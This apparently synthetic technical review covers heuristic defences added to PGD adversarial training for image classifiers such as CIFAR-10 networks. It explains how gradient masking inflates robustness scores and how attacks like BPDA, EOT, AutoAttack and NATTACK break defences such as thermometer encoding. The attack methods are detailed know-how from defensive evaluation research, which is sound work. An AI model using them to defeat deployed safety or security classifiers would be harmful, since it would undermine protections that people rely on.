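# Heuristic defences added to PGD adversarial training, and which of them hold up under stronger attacks

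## PGD adversarial training and the places where a further defence can be added

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by teaching it to correctly label images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. The standard version uses projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. Since 2018, researchers have added many components to PGD adversarial training, including coded inputs, random activations, denoising layers and extra loss terms, and their papers usually report higher robustness. Nearly all of these components are heuristic defences, meaning that they have experimental support but no proof. Stronger attacks have since erased many of the reported gains, and identifying the gains that lasted requires some care about what counts as an attack and what a robustness score measures.

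### Adversarial examples, the attacker and the budget

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a changed image x′ that is a small distance from the original x and that the classifier labels incorrectly. Most of this literature measures distance with the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and caps that change at a perturbation budget written ε (epsilon).

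The running example is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker may raise or lower every value at once by up to 8. A person would still give the altered picture the same label. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, an undefended network with ordinary training labels 94.78% of the clean test images correctly, but 0.0% of them under attack.

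The budget is a convention that only roughly matches what people can see. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by far more than 8, though hardly anyone would notice, while noise on a smooth patch of sky can be visible even within a small budget. A robustness score at 8/255 therefore measures robustness to changes within that budget and gives little assurance about others.

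A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may do. The relevant one here is the white-box model, in which the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draws. It also makes no sense to limit the attacker's computing time artificially. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a defence that lengthens the search for an adversarial example from one second to ten, which they do not count as a gain in robustness.

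### The min-max objective and one step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that any permitted perturbation δ could cause:

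$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on the current network. The minimum outside is training against that attack. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. With the CIFAR-10 settings that Mądry and colleagues used, one training step on a batch of images goes like this:

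1. Random start: add to each pixel value a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Signed gradient step: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, not its size.
3. Projection: return any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything between 0 and 255. Steps 2 and 3 run seven times.
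4. Weight update: compute the loss on the images that result, and adjust θ to lower it, exactly as ordinary training does with clean images.

Suppose one pixel value is originally 100 and may range from 92 to 108. The random start adds 5, putting it at 105. The gradient is positive, so the first step raises the value to 107, which is still within the range. The gradient is positive again, and the second step raises it to 109. That is 9 away from the original, so the projection brings it back to 108 (from 0.427 to 0.424 on the 0-to-1 scale). If the second gradient had been negative, the value would have returned to 105 and needed no projection. The other 3,071 values go through the same procedure at the same time, and the network trains on the resulting image after the seventh round.

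PGD adversarial training takes eight times as much computing time per batch as ordinary training. Each of the seven attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, partly explains why training on these images should lower the worst-case loss. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that improves the whole objective. Neither condition holds here, since common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, starting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so the team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

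Their experiments also showed that adversarial training can fail when the inner attack (the attack inside the training loop) is too weak. At large perturbation budgets, networks trained on examples from a single gradient step overfitted to that narrow set of examples and had no robustness against PGD. Every addition to PGD training carries the same risk, because a component that hinders the inner attack leaves the network training on easy examples.

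### Why a robust accuracy is only an upper bound

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. There are too many perturbations to check them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of permitted versions of one image has nearly 3,800 digits. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that are still labelled correctly after an attack. Any adversarial example that the attack missed makes this number too high, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

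A proof can give a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, but heuristic defences come without one. A few networks have both a proven lower bound and an upper bound measured by attacks. For example, one small network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

Attackers and defenders therefore face different burdens of proof. Anyone can verify an adversarial example by checking that it lies within the budget and that the classifier gets it wrong. A failed attack is harder to interpret. There may be no adversarial example near that image, or the attack may have missed one, for instance because the gradients are masked and do not lead to it. Even after a hundred failed attacks, either explanation could be true. Athalye and colleagues conclude that one working attack is enough to refute a claim of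 robustness, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

A network's accuracy under one attack can be far higher than its true robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a network that kept 89.48% accuracy against a strong variant of PGD but 0.00% against another variant that maximised a different loss.

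### The baseline from 2018

PGD adversarial training alone has held up far better. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack their CIFAR-10 network in a public contest, *cifar10 challenge*. They released the network's weights in December 2017 and kept a table of results. The weights have not changed, so the scores below differ only in the attack. The last score comes from AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled as a minimum test.

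| Attack on the released network (budget 8/255) | Date | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One signed gradient step | December 2017 | 55.55% |
| PGD, 20 steps | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

The second row is the "47%" that papers of the time quote for PGD training. (The 2017 paper gives 45.8%, apparently for a different training run.) Almost three years of stronger attacks lowered this figure by three points, a small drop for this field. The four parts of AutoAttack, run separately, leave accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%. The combined figure is lower than any of these because the attacks succeed on slightly different images. Of the 10,000 test images, 24 withstood the strongest part but fell to one of the others.

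Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images. The released network labels 87.14% of them correctly, whereas Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% from the same kind of network without adversarial training. Larger networks, better training recipes and hundreds of millions of synthetic images have since raised the best robust accuracy for adversarial training to 73.71%, according to RobustBench in April 2026.

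### Where a further component can go

A designer can add a defence at several points in the training step. The earliest is the input, where a function placed in front of the network can recode the pixel values, crop or compress the image, or pass it through a generative model meant to remove the perturbation. A defence can also change the activations, the values passed from one layer to the next, by setting some to zero at random or keeping only the largest. Finally, a designer can add new layers to the network, such as blocks that smooth the internal features.

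The other two places are the loss and the inner attack, both part of the training procedure. A defence can add a term to the loss, such as a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. It can also change the inner attack to take fewer steps or to optimise something other than the loss on the correct label.

The choice among these places affects how an attacker must proceed. Input functions, altered activations and new layers remain in the classifier after training, so an attack has to compute gradients through them. If a component has no usable gradient, plain PGD stalls, and the attacker must substitute a smooth function on the backward pass (BPDA) or, for a random component, average over many draws (EOT). Changing the loss or the inner attack produces an ordinary network with different weights, so standard attacks run without modification. Those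 weights can still mask gradients, for example by producing outputs so extreme that the usual loss goes flat and the computed gradient rounds to zero.

A component can be added during training or afterwards. If it is present during training, every inner attack runs through it, so the weights can adapt to it, but if it degrades the gradients, the network trains on weak adversarial examples. Adding it to a robust network that has already been trained avoids that risk, but the weights have not adapted to it, and an attacker can often reuse adversarial examples found on the network without it.

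Two entries on RobustBench scored lower when tested with attacks beyond the standard AutoAttack. Stable Neural ODE, which adds a block that solves a differential equation to a robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. When the evaluators added examples made against the original network, the score fell to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of what appears to be the original network. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their mean. Added to the 73.71% network at the top of the leaderboard, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a PGD variant that used BPDA. The lower score is 0.6 points below the original network's, which is too small a difference to call harm, but MeanSparse no longer shows a gain.

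### When a component survives

A component survives if adding it to PGD adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy than PGD adversarial training alone under the strongest published attack. Both must be tested with the same budget, the same training data and comparable networks. Survival is provisional because both scores are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and they are rarely equally tight. Researchers routinely try new attacks on Mądry's released network, as Croce and colleagues note, whereas a new defence has often faced only the attacks its designers ran, which can inflate its initial score.

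An added defence needs to be tested against a baseline network of comparable size, because a larger network can be more robust without any new component. RobustBench lists several networks of different sizes from a 2021 paper on data augmentation, all trained with one million synthetic images. The smallest reaches 56.66% robust accuracy and the largest 64.58%. A designer who adds a component and enlarges the network at the same time could therefore report a gain of about eight points that comes entirely from the larger network.

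Comparison with an undefended network is even more misleading. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and claimed a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. At the same budget, adversarial training alone scored 47% and the encoding alone scored 0%, so adding the encoding to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 17 points. An undefended network scores about zero, so comparing the combined defence with it would make the encoding look partly effective.

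## Stronger attacks and what each one exposes

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails when the gradient is missing, noisy or close to zero. It also fails with poor settings. Researchers have found corrections for most of these failures, and the drop in a defence's measured accuracy after a correction shows how much of that accuracy came from the attack failing.

### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

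Athalye and colleagues describe three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are nonexistent or wrong because part of the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, which makes the gradient for one random draw a poor guide to the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network in a loop, feeding each output back in as the next input. This loop is equivalent to an extremely deep network, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control during backpropagation.

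The remedy for shattered gradients is BPDA. Suppose a defence puts a function g in front of the classifier f, and g rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A value of 108 becomes 96, and so do 107 and 109. Small changes to the pixel have no effect, so the derivative of g is zero and PGD stands still. But g(x) stays fairly close to x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. The attacker therefore runs the real rounding on the forward pass and ignores it on the backward pass:

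$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the example, the attacker computes the network's gradient at 96 and uses it to change the pixel, whose value is 108. If the gradient is positive, three steps of 2 raise the pixel to 114, which rounds to 128, so a change of 6 in the image changes the network's input by 32.

The same method works for a layer with unusable gradients anywhere in the network, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker should use this substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. BPDA tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD because each step uses an approximate gradient.

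EOT deals with stochastic gradients. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write it for any classifier f with internal randomness r:

$$\text{EOT gradient} \;=\; \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \nabla_x f(x; r_2) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n}$$

Each of r_1 to r_n is a fresh draw, and the average approximates the gradient of the classifier's expected output. If a defence shifts the image by a random distance, an attack that uses a single draw finds a perturbation suited to that shift. Averaging over many draws keeps the directions that help for most shifts, while the others largely cancel out. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA when a component is both random and non-differentiable.

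To get around vanishing and exploding gradients, Athalye and colleagues use reparameterisation, which changes the variable over which the attack searches. Let g be the loop that cleans an image before it reaches the classifier f. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, so that the loop leaves every image produced by h unchanged. The attack then searches over z and takes gradients through f(h(z)), which avoids differentiating the loop. If g moves each image to the nearest one that a generative model can produce, for instance, h can be the generative model itself. One defence of this type failed this strict condition because it did not return such images exactly unchanged, so Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead.

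### Poor settings and a loss that goes flat

An attack can also fail on a network with good gradients. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence whose designers had tested it with only 10 PGD steps. With 100 steps, accuracy on 100 test images fell from 48% to 0%. They also found that the PGD code in the four most popular Python attack libraries returned the last point of the search, even when only an earlier point had fooled the classifier.

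Running PGD for more steps does not make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps with various fixed step sizes, and the loss usually levelled off early, below the highest loss they found. A single run can also get stuck near a poor starting point, so careful evaluators restart from several random points. On Mądry's released network, ten restarts lowered the score by 1.8 points.

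The usual loss causes a subtler problem. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit and written z, and picks the class with the highest one. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, converts the logits into probabilities p and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} \;=\; (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y \;+\; \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

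If p_y is almost 1, every multiplier in this formula is almost 0. A designer can cause this without changing a single decision, simply by multiplying all the logits by a constant. Take three classes with logits 4, 2 and 1, where the first class is correct:

| | Original network | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 1 | 400, 200, 100 |
| Decision | class 1 | class 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | almost 1, about 10⁻⁸⁷, about 10⁻¹³⁰ |
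| Multipliers in the gradient | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | 0, 0, 0 |
| DLR loss | −0.667 | −0.667 |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the two small probabilities to zero and the large one to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and PGD does not change the image.

The last row of the table gives the remedy that Croce and Hein proposed, the Difference of Logits Ratio:

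$$\mathrm{DLR} \;=\; \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_y}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here z_rival is the highest logit among the wrong classes, while z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits of all. The numerator is z_rival minus the correct class's logit, so the loss is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses only the numerator, so it still depends on the size of the logits. In Croce and Hein's comparison, this older loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network, and never more than 5 points better.

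On some published networks, the choice of attack loss greatly changes the measured accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 79.67% accuracy against an attack on the cross-entropy loss but 41.16% against an attack on a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Nearly every entry of the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make plain PGD much more effective.

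### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack packages several of these corrections so that the user has no settings to choose. Two of its four parts are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step of twice the budget. At 8/255 this is 16 on the pixel scale, enough to carry a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. A run of 100 steps has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

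- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step size there.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point so far. It explores the permitted region with large steps early on, then refines the best point with smaller ones. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.

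One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy and the other maximises DLR. The choice of loss matters more than the step-size rule. Across 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 54.84% under the fixed-step variant that was most often the strongest attack. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.53%.

The third part, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as locally flat and uses the gradients of the logits to find the nearest point on it. The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. The standard set aims DLR and FAB at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each, and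 gives Square Attack 5,000 queries to the network. An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it.

This variety matters because each part fails badly on some networks. On one network with sparse activations, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. APGD lowered it to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with DLR, while Square Attack, normally the weakest part, lowered it to 20.44%. Together, the attacks lowered it to 18.50%. DLR can also fail when a defence gives almost equal scores to all classes for unfamiliar inputs, because the loss's denominator becomes tiny. When Pintor and colleagues attacked such a defence, APGD left 20% accuracy with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy.

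For randomised networks, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at every APGD step (EOT with n = 20), and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the network. They leave out FAB because the points it returns lie so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw can undo the misclassification. On one randomised network, FAB left 63% accuracy, while APGD with cross-entropy left 12%.

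### Warning signs of masked gradients

An evaluator would like to know whether gradients are masked before trusting a score. Athalye and colleagues list five signs, each of them a result that should be impossible if the attack works properly:

- A single gradient step beats a long iterative attack, probably because the iterative attack is stuck at a local optimum.
- A black-box attack, which cannot see the network's weights, beats a white-box attack.
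- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could simply replace them with images of another class.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five as evidence that a defence's robustness was real. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. It showed none of the five signs in its designers' tests.

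Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a form of adversarial training that takes less compute. At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD, and the network with the default form of noise kept 60.60%, almost 10 points more. When they averaged 25 gradients per step, the second figure fell to 44.50%, more than 6 points below the network without noise. All 16 combinations of noise type, network and budget they tried scored below their baselines under PGD with EOT. Passing the check for the five signs is therefore poor evidence for a random defence until someone has also attacked it with EOT.

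### Tests of the attack

Pintor and colleagues replaced these general signs with six measurements taken from the attack as it runs, each tied to a correction:

| Failure | How to detect it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image | EOT |
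| Discarded success | The final point fails, but an earlier one fooled the classifier | Return the best point |
| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total progress | More steps or a larger step size |
| Attack on a poor stand-in | The example fools the substitute network but not the defended one | Include every component in the attack |
| Dead end | An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails | Change the loss |

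The measurements were tested on seven defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong. At least one measurement indicated a problem in each evaluation. After the evaluations were corrected, the defences' accuracies fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. None of the measurements indicated a problem for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one.

The dead-end alarm is harder to interpret. It also went off for six respected robust networks when Pintor and colleagues attacked them with APGD. They concluded that these evaluations were unreliable, but they checked only ten images per network. For one of the six, a 2019 network by Carmon and colleagues, stronger attacks have since lowered the score only from 59.53% under AutoAttack to 59.38%. An attack can also miss adversarial examples without triggering any alarm, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge.

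Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, took a more direct approach. They planted an adversarial example and checked whether the attack could find it. Their binarisation test works as follows for each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the permitted region around the image, and others on its edge.
2. Pass all the points through the defended network up to its last layer.
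3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to give the inner points one label and the edge points another. If the new layer cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the defence's original attack from the clean image. Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.
5. Sample random points, about as many as the attack used, to check that the task is not too easy.

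An attack passes the test if it finds the planted adversarial example for at least 95% of images and clearly beats random sampling. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original attacks on thirteen published defences, and eleven failed it. One of the failed attacks found the planted example only 4% of the time. Its evaluators had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. With this error fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack scored perfectly on the test and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

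Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. One flawed evaluation passed because its attack was sound, but the attack used the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. Another passed because the planted examples were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the later attacks failed it but considerably lowered their targets' accuracy, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

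### Can a standard test replace an attack designed by hand?

Croce and Hein argue for a standard test because defence designers choose and tune their own attacks, and often do so badly even when they follow published guidelines. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, which removes that choice and makes scores comparable. Without any tuning, it found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic networks. Croce and Hein recommend testing every new defence against AutoAttack, but they do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

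Tramèr and colleagues hold that no one can automate adaptive attacks. They used existing techniques to substantially lower the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, even though nearly all new defence papers by 2020 included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences.

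Their deeper reason is that some evaluations maximised a loss whose highest value did not correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect search would have failed. A better step-size rule cannot fix this. Someone has to understand the defence well enough to write a suitable loss. For example, an attack on a defence that detects and rejects suspicious inputs must both fool the classifier and avoid rejection, but AutoAttack's losses do not account for rejection. On one such defence, Pintor and colleagues found that accuracy was 68% under APGD with the DLR loss and 1% under a suitably corrected attack.

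The two positions agree that a low AutoAttack score refutes a claim of robustness, but they differ on how strongly a high score supports one. AutoAttack has usually been hard to improve on when a designer has changed only the training loss or the inner attack, but it can overestimate robustness when an added component remains in the classifier. Pintor and colleagues could not run APGD directly on a defence that included JPEG compression, so they attacked the network without the compression and transferred the adversarial examples to the full defence. This left accuracies of 51% and 70%, whereas BPDA through the full defence left 1%.

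AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients, and RobustBench flags an entry if Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) similarly uses Square Attack as evidence that obfuscated gradients did not inflate its results. But Square Attack is too weak to rule out moderate inflation. The network by Carmon and colleagues kept 66.63% accuracy under Square Attack alone and 59.53% under the full set of attacks. Masked gradients could therefore have added about seven points to that network's score before Square Attack revealed them, and many added components claim gains no larger than that.

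### Stronger standard attacks since 2020

A program can also choose which attacks to run. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) describe a program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per step of computation. They built their sets on two older networks, then applied them unchanged to 45 leading entries on RobustBench. For 29 of these entries, they found a lower accuracy than anyone had before. The reductions were tiny at the top of the CIFAR-10 list, where the best network went from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.53%.

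*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) improves the choice of wrong classes to aim at. AutoAttack tries the nine with the highest scores, whereas MALT ranks the classes using the assumption that the network is almost linear near the image. It beats AutoAttack on several robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and runs more than five times faster. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of the checking, with a stage that screens for masked gradients before the main attacks begin.

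AutoAttack remained the standard in 2026. RobustBench still used it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at the usual perturbation budget. Some researchers run a reduced version to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which makes its scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. This matters little if a designer tests the baseline the same way, but it could create a small apparent gain if the designer takes the baseline's score from RobustBench.

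## Thermometer encoding of the input

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, in which the number of ones grows with the value, like the column in a thermometer. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) combined this code with adversarial training and reported a gain of 29 points on CIFAR-10.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because networks respond to their inputs in a largely linear way. In a linear system, many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit in the first layer multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.1, an attacker who moves every value by 0.031 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by about 9.5. Buckman and colleagues wanted an input format that would break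 this linearity.

### The code and its effect on a small change

With l levels, a pixel value x between 0 and 1 becomes a list of l bits. Athalye and colleagues define the k-th bit as

$$\tau(x)_k \;=\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The value 0.66 exceeds the first six, so its code is 1111110000. The last bit is always 0 because no pixel value exceeds 1. Some texts swap the ones and zeros, which preserves the information. For example, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, encodes 0.13 as 0111111111, while the formula above gives 1000000000.

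The code preserves the order of the levels. The codes for 0.66 and 0.75 differ in one bit, and those for 0.66 and 0.15 differ in five. The first layer also has a separate weight for each bit. An ordinary pixel x contributes w·x to a unit's sum, which is linear in x. An encoded pixel with six bits on contributes w₁ + w₂ + … + w₆, so its contribution is a step function of x, and training can set the height of each step independently.

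The staircase is flat between thresholds, so the code removes any perturbation that doesn't cross one. At a budget of 0.031, an attacker can move a pixel value of 0.66 anywhere from 0.629 to 0.691. No threshold lies in that range, so the code stays the same. But a pixel at 0.69 can reach 0.721, and a rise of just over 0.01 is enough to turn its code from 1111110000 into 1111111000. The input to the first layer then changes as much as if the pixel had moved by a whole level.

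Pixels like the second are common. An interior level is 0.1 wide, and the attacker can push any value within 0.031 of either end into a neighbouring level. If values are spread evenly within the level, that is 62% of them. The lowest and highest levels have only one neighbour, so the share there is 31%. For an image whose values are spread evenly over the whole scale, the attacker can therefore change the codes of about 1,700 of the 3,072 values. Finer levels let the attacker change more codes. With sixteen levels, each is 0.0625 wide, so almost every interior value can cross a threshold.

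### Training against LS-PGA

PGD cannot attack the encoded network directly, because the slope of a staircase is zero wherever it exists. Buckman and colleagues therefore built their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA), which searches over codes instead of pixel values:

1. For each pixel, list the levels within the budget. The value 0.66 has one, and 0.69 has two.
2. Give every listed level a random score, and use a softmax to turn each pixel's scores into weights that add up to 1.
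3. Feed the network the weighted average of the codes. If its two levels have equal weights, 0.69 enters the network as 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which now exists, and move each score by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 while sharpening the softmax, so that the weights approach 0 or 1. At the end, keep the level with the highest score for each pixel.

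LS-PGA replaced PGD in the training loop. For each batch, seven steps of the attack against the current network produced a set of codes, and the weight update then lowered the loss on those codes.

Buckman and colleagues reported that the combination raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from the earlier record of 50.00% to 79.16%. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 93.20% to 94.30%. The 50% that Athalye and colleagues quote is a separate result, for the encoding without adversarial training under LS-PGA at a budget of 0.031.

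In their original experiments, Buckman and colleagues also tested the encoded network on adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues point out that these examples lowered its accuracy to 67%, whereas LS-PGA, with full access to the encoded network, left it at 80%. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of masked gradients. LS-PGA had missed adversarial examples on at least 13% of the test images.

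### The BPDA attack

To attack the encoded network with BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth substitute for the code on the backward pass. They chose

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k \;=\; \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\; 0\right),\; 1\right)$$

and wrote that rounding this down gives the thermometer code. With these definitions, that cannot be right. Since x is at most 1 and k is at least 1, the substitute never exceeds 1 − 1/l, so rounding down always gives 0. Rounding up gives the correct result. If x is above the threshold k/l, the substitute lies strictly between 0 and 1 and rounds up to 1. If x is at or below the threshold, the substitute is exactly 0 and stays there. Hence

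$$\tau(x)_k \;=\; \left\lceil \hat{\tau}(x)_k \right\rceil$$

For an input value of 0.66 and ten levels, the substitute is 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0, 0. Rounding these values up gives 1111110000, while rounding them down gives ten zeros. The mistake of rounding down does not affect the attack, because BPDA uses only the slope of the substitute.

That slope is 1 for every bit that is on and 0 for every bit that is off. To get a gradient for the pixel, the attacker adds up the network's gradients for the bits that are on, then takes a signed step and projects the result back into the permitted pixel range. This gradient is crude, but the attack still works over many steps. For a pixel value of 0.69, for example, the gradient includes the first six bits but ignores the seventh, which a small increase would switch on.

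Under BPDA, thermometer encoding without adversarial training had 0% accuracy, and only 1% at a smaller perturbation budget of 0.015. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under BPDA, lower than the 47% of adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues had first reproduced the combined defence's 80% accuracy under LS-PGA, so the drop to 30% came from the change of attack.

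They blame LS-PGA, the inner attack used in training, because a network trained only on its examples had not adapted to the stronger ones that BPDA finds. LS-PGA may be weak partly because it takes gradients at averaged codes, which no real image produces. BPDA uses the true code in its forward pass, and thermometer encoding is the defence against which BPDA became many times weaker without that step.

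### Attacks without gradients

The black-box attack in *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) did even more damage. It searches for a distribution of perturbations instead of a single one. The attack draws 300 perturbations from a normal distribution, clips them to the budget, and runs the network on each perturbed image. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the draws that brought the network closest to an error. It repeats these steps up to 600 times. The code of a single pixel jumps at a threshold, but the average loss over many draws changes smoothly, so the attack can make progress without using the network's gradient.

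Li and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding that Athalye and colleagues used. They report the share of correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded. We calculated the robust accuracies below by multiplying the clean accuracy by the share on which the attack failed. ZOO and QL are older black-box attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs.

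| Attack (budget 0.031) | Adversarial training alone | Encoding alone | Encoding with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 92.8% | 88.5% |
| ZOO | 72.5% | 92.8% | 88.5% |
| QL | 52.1% | 3.2% | 51.1% |
| BPDA | 46.4% | 0% | 21.2% |
| NATTACK | 45.5% | 0% | 7.8% |

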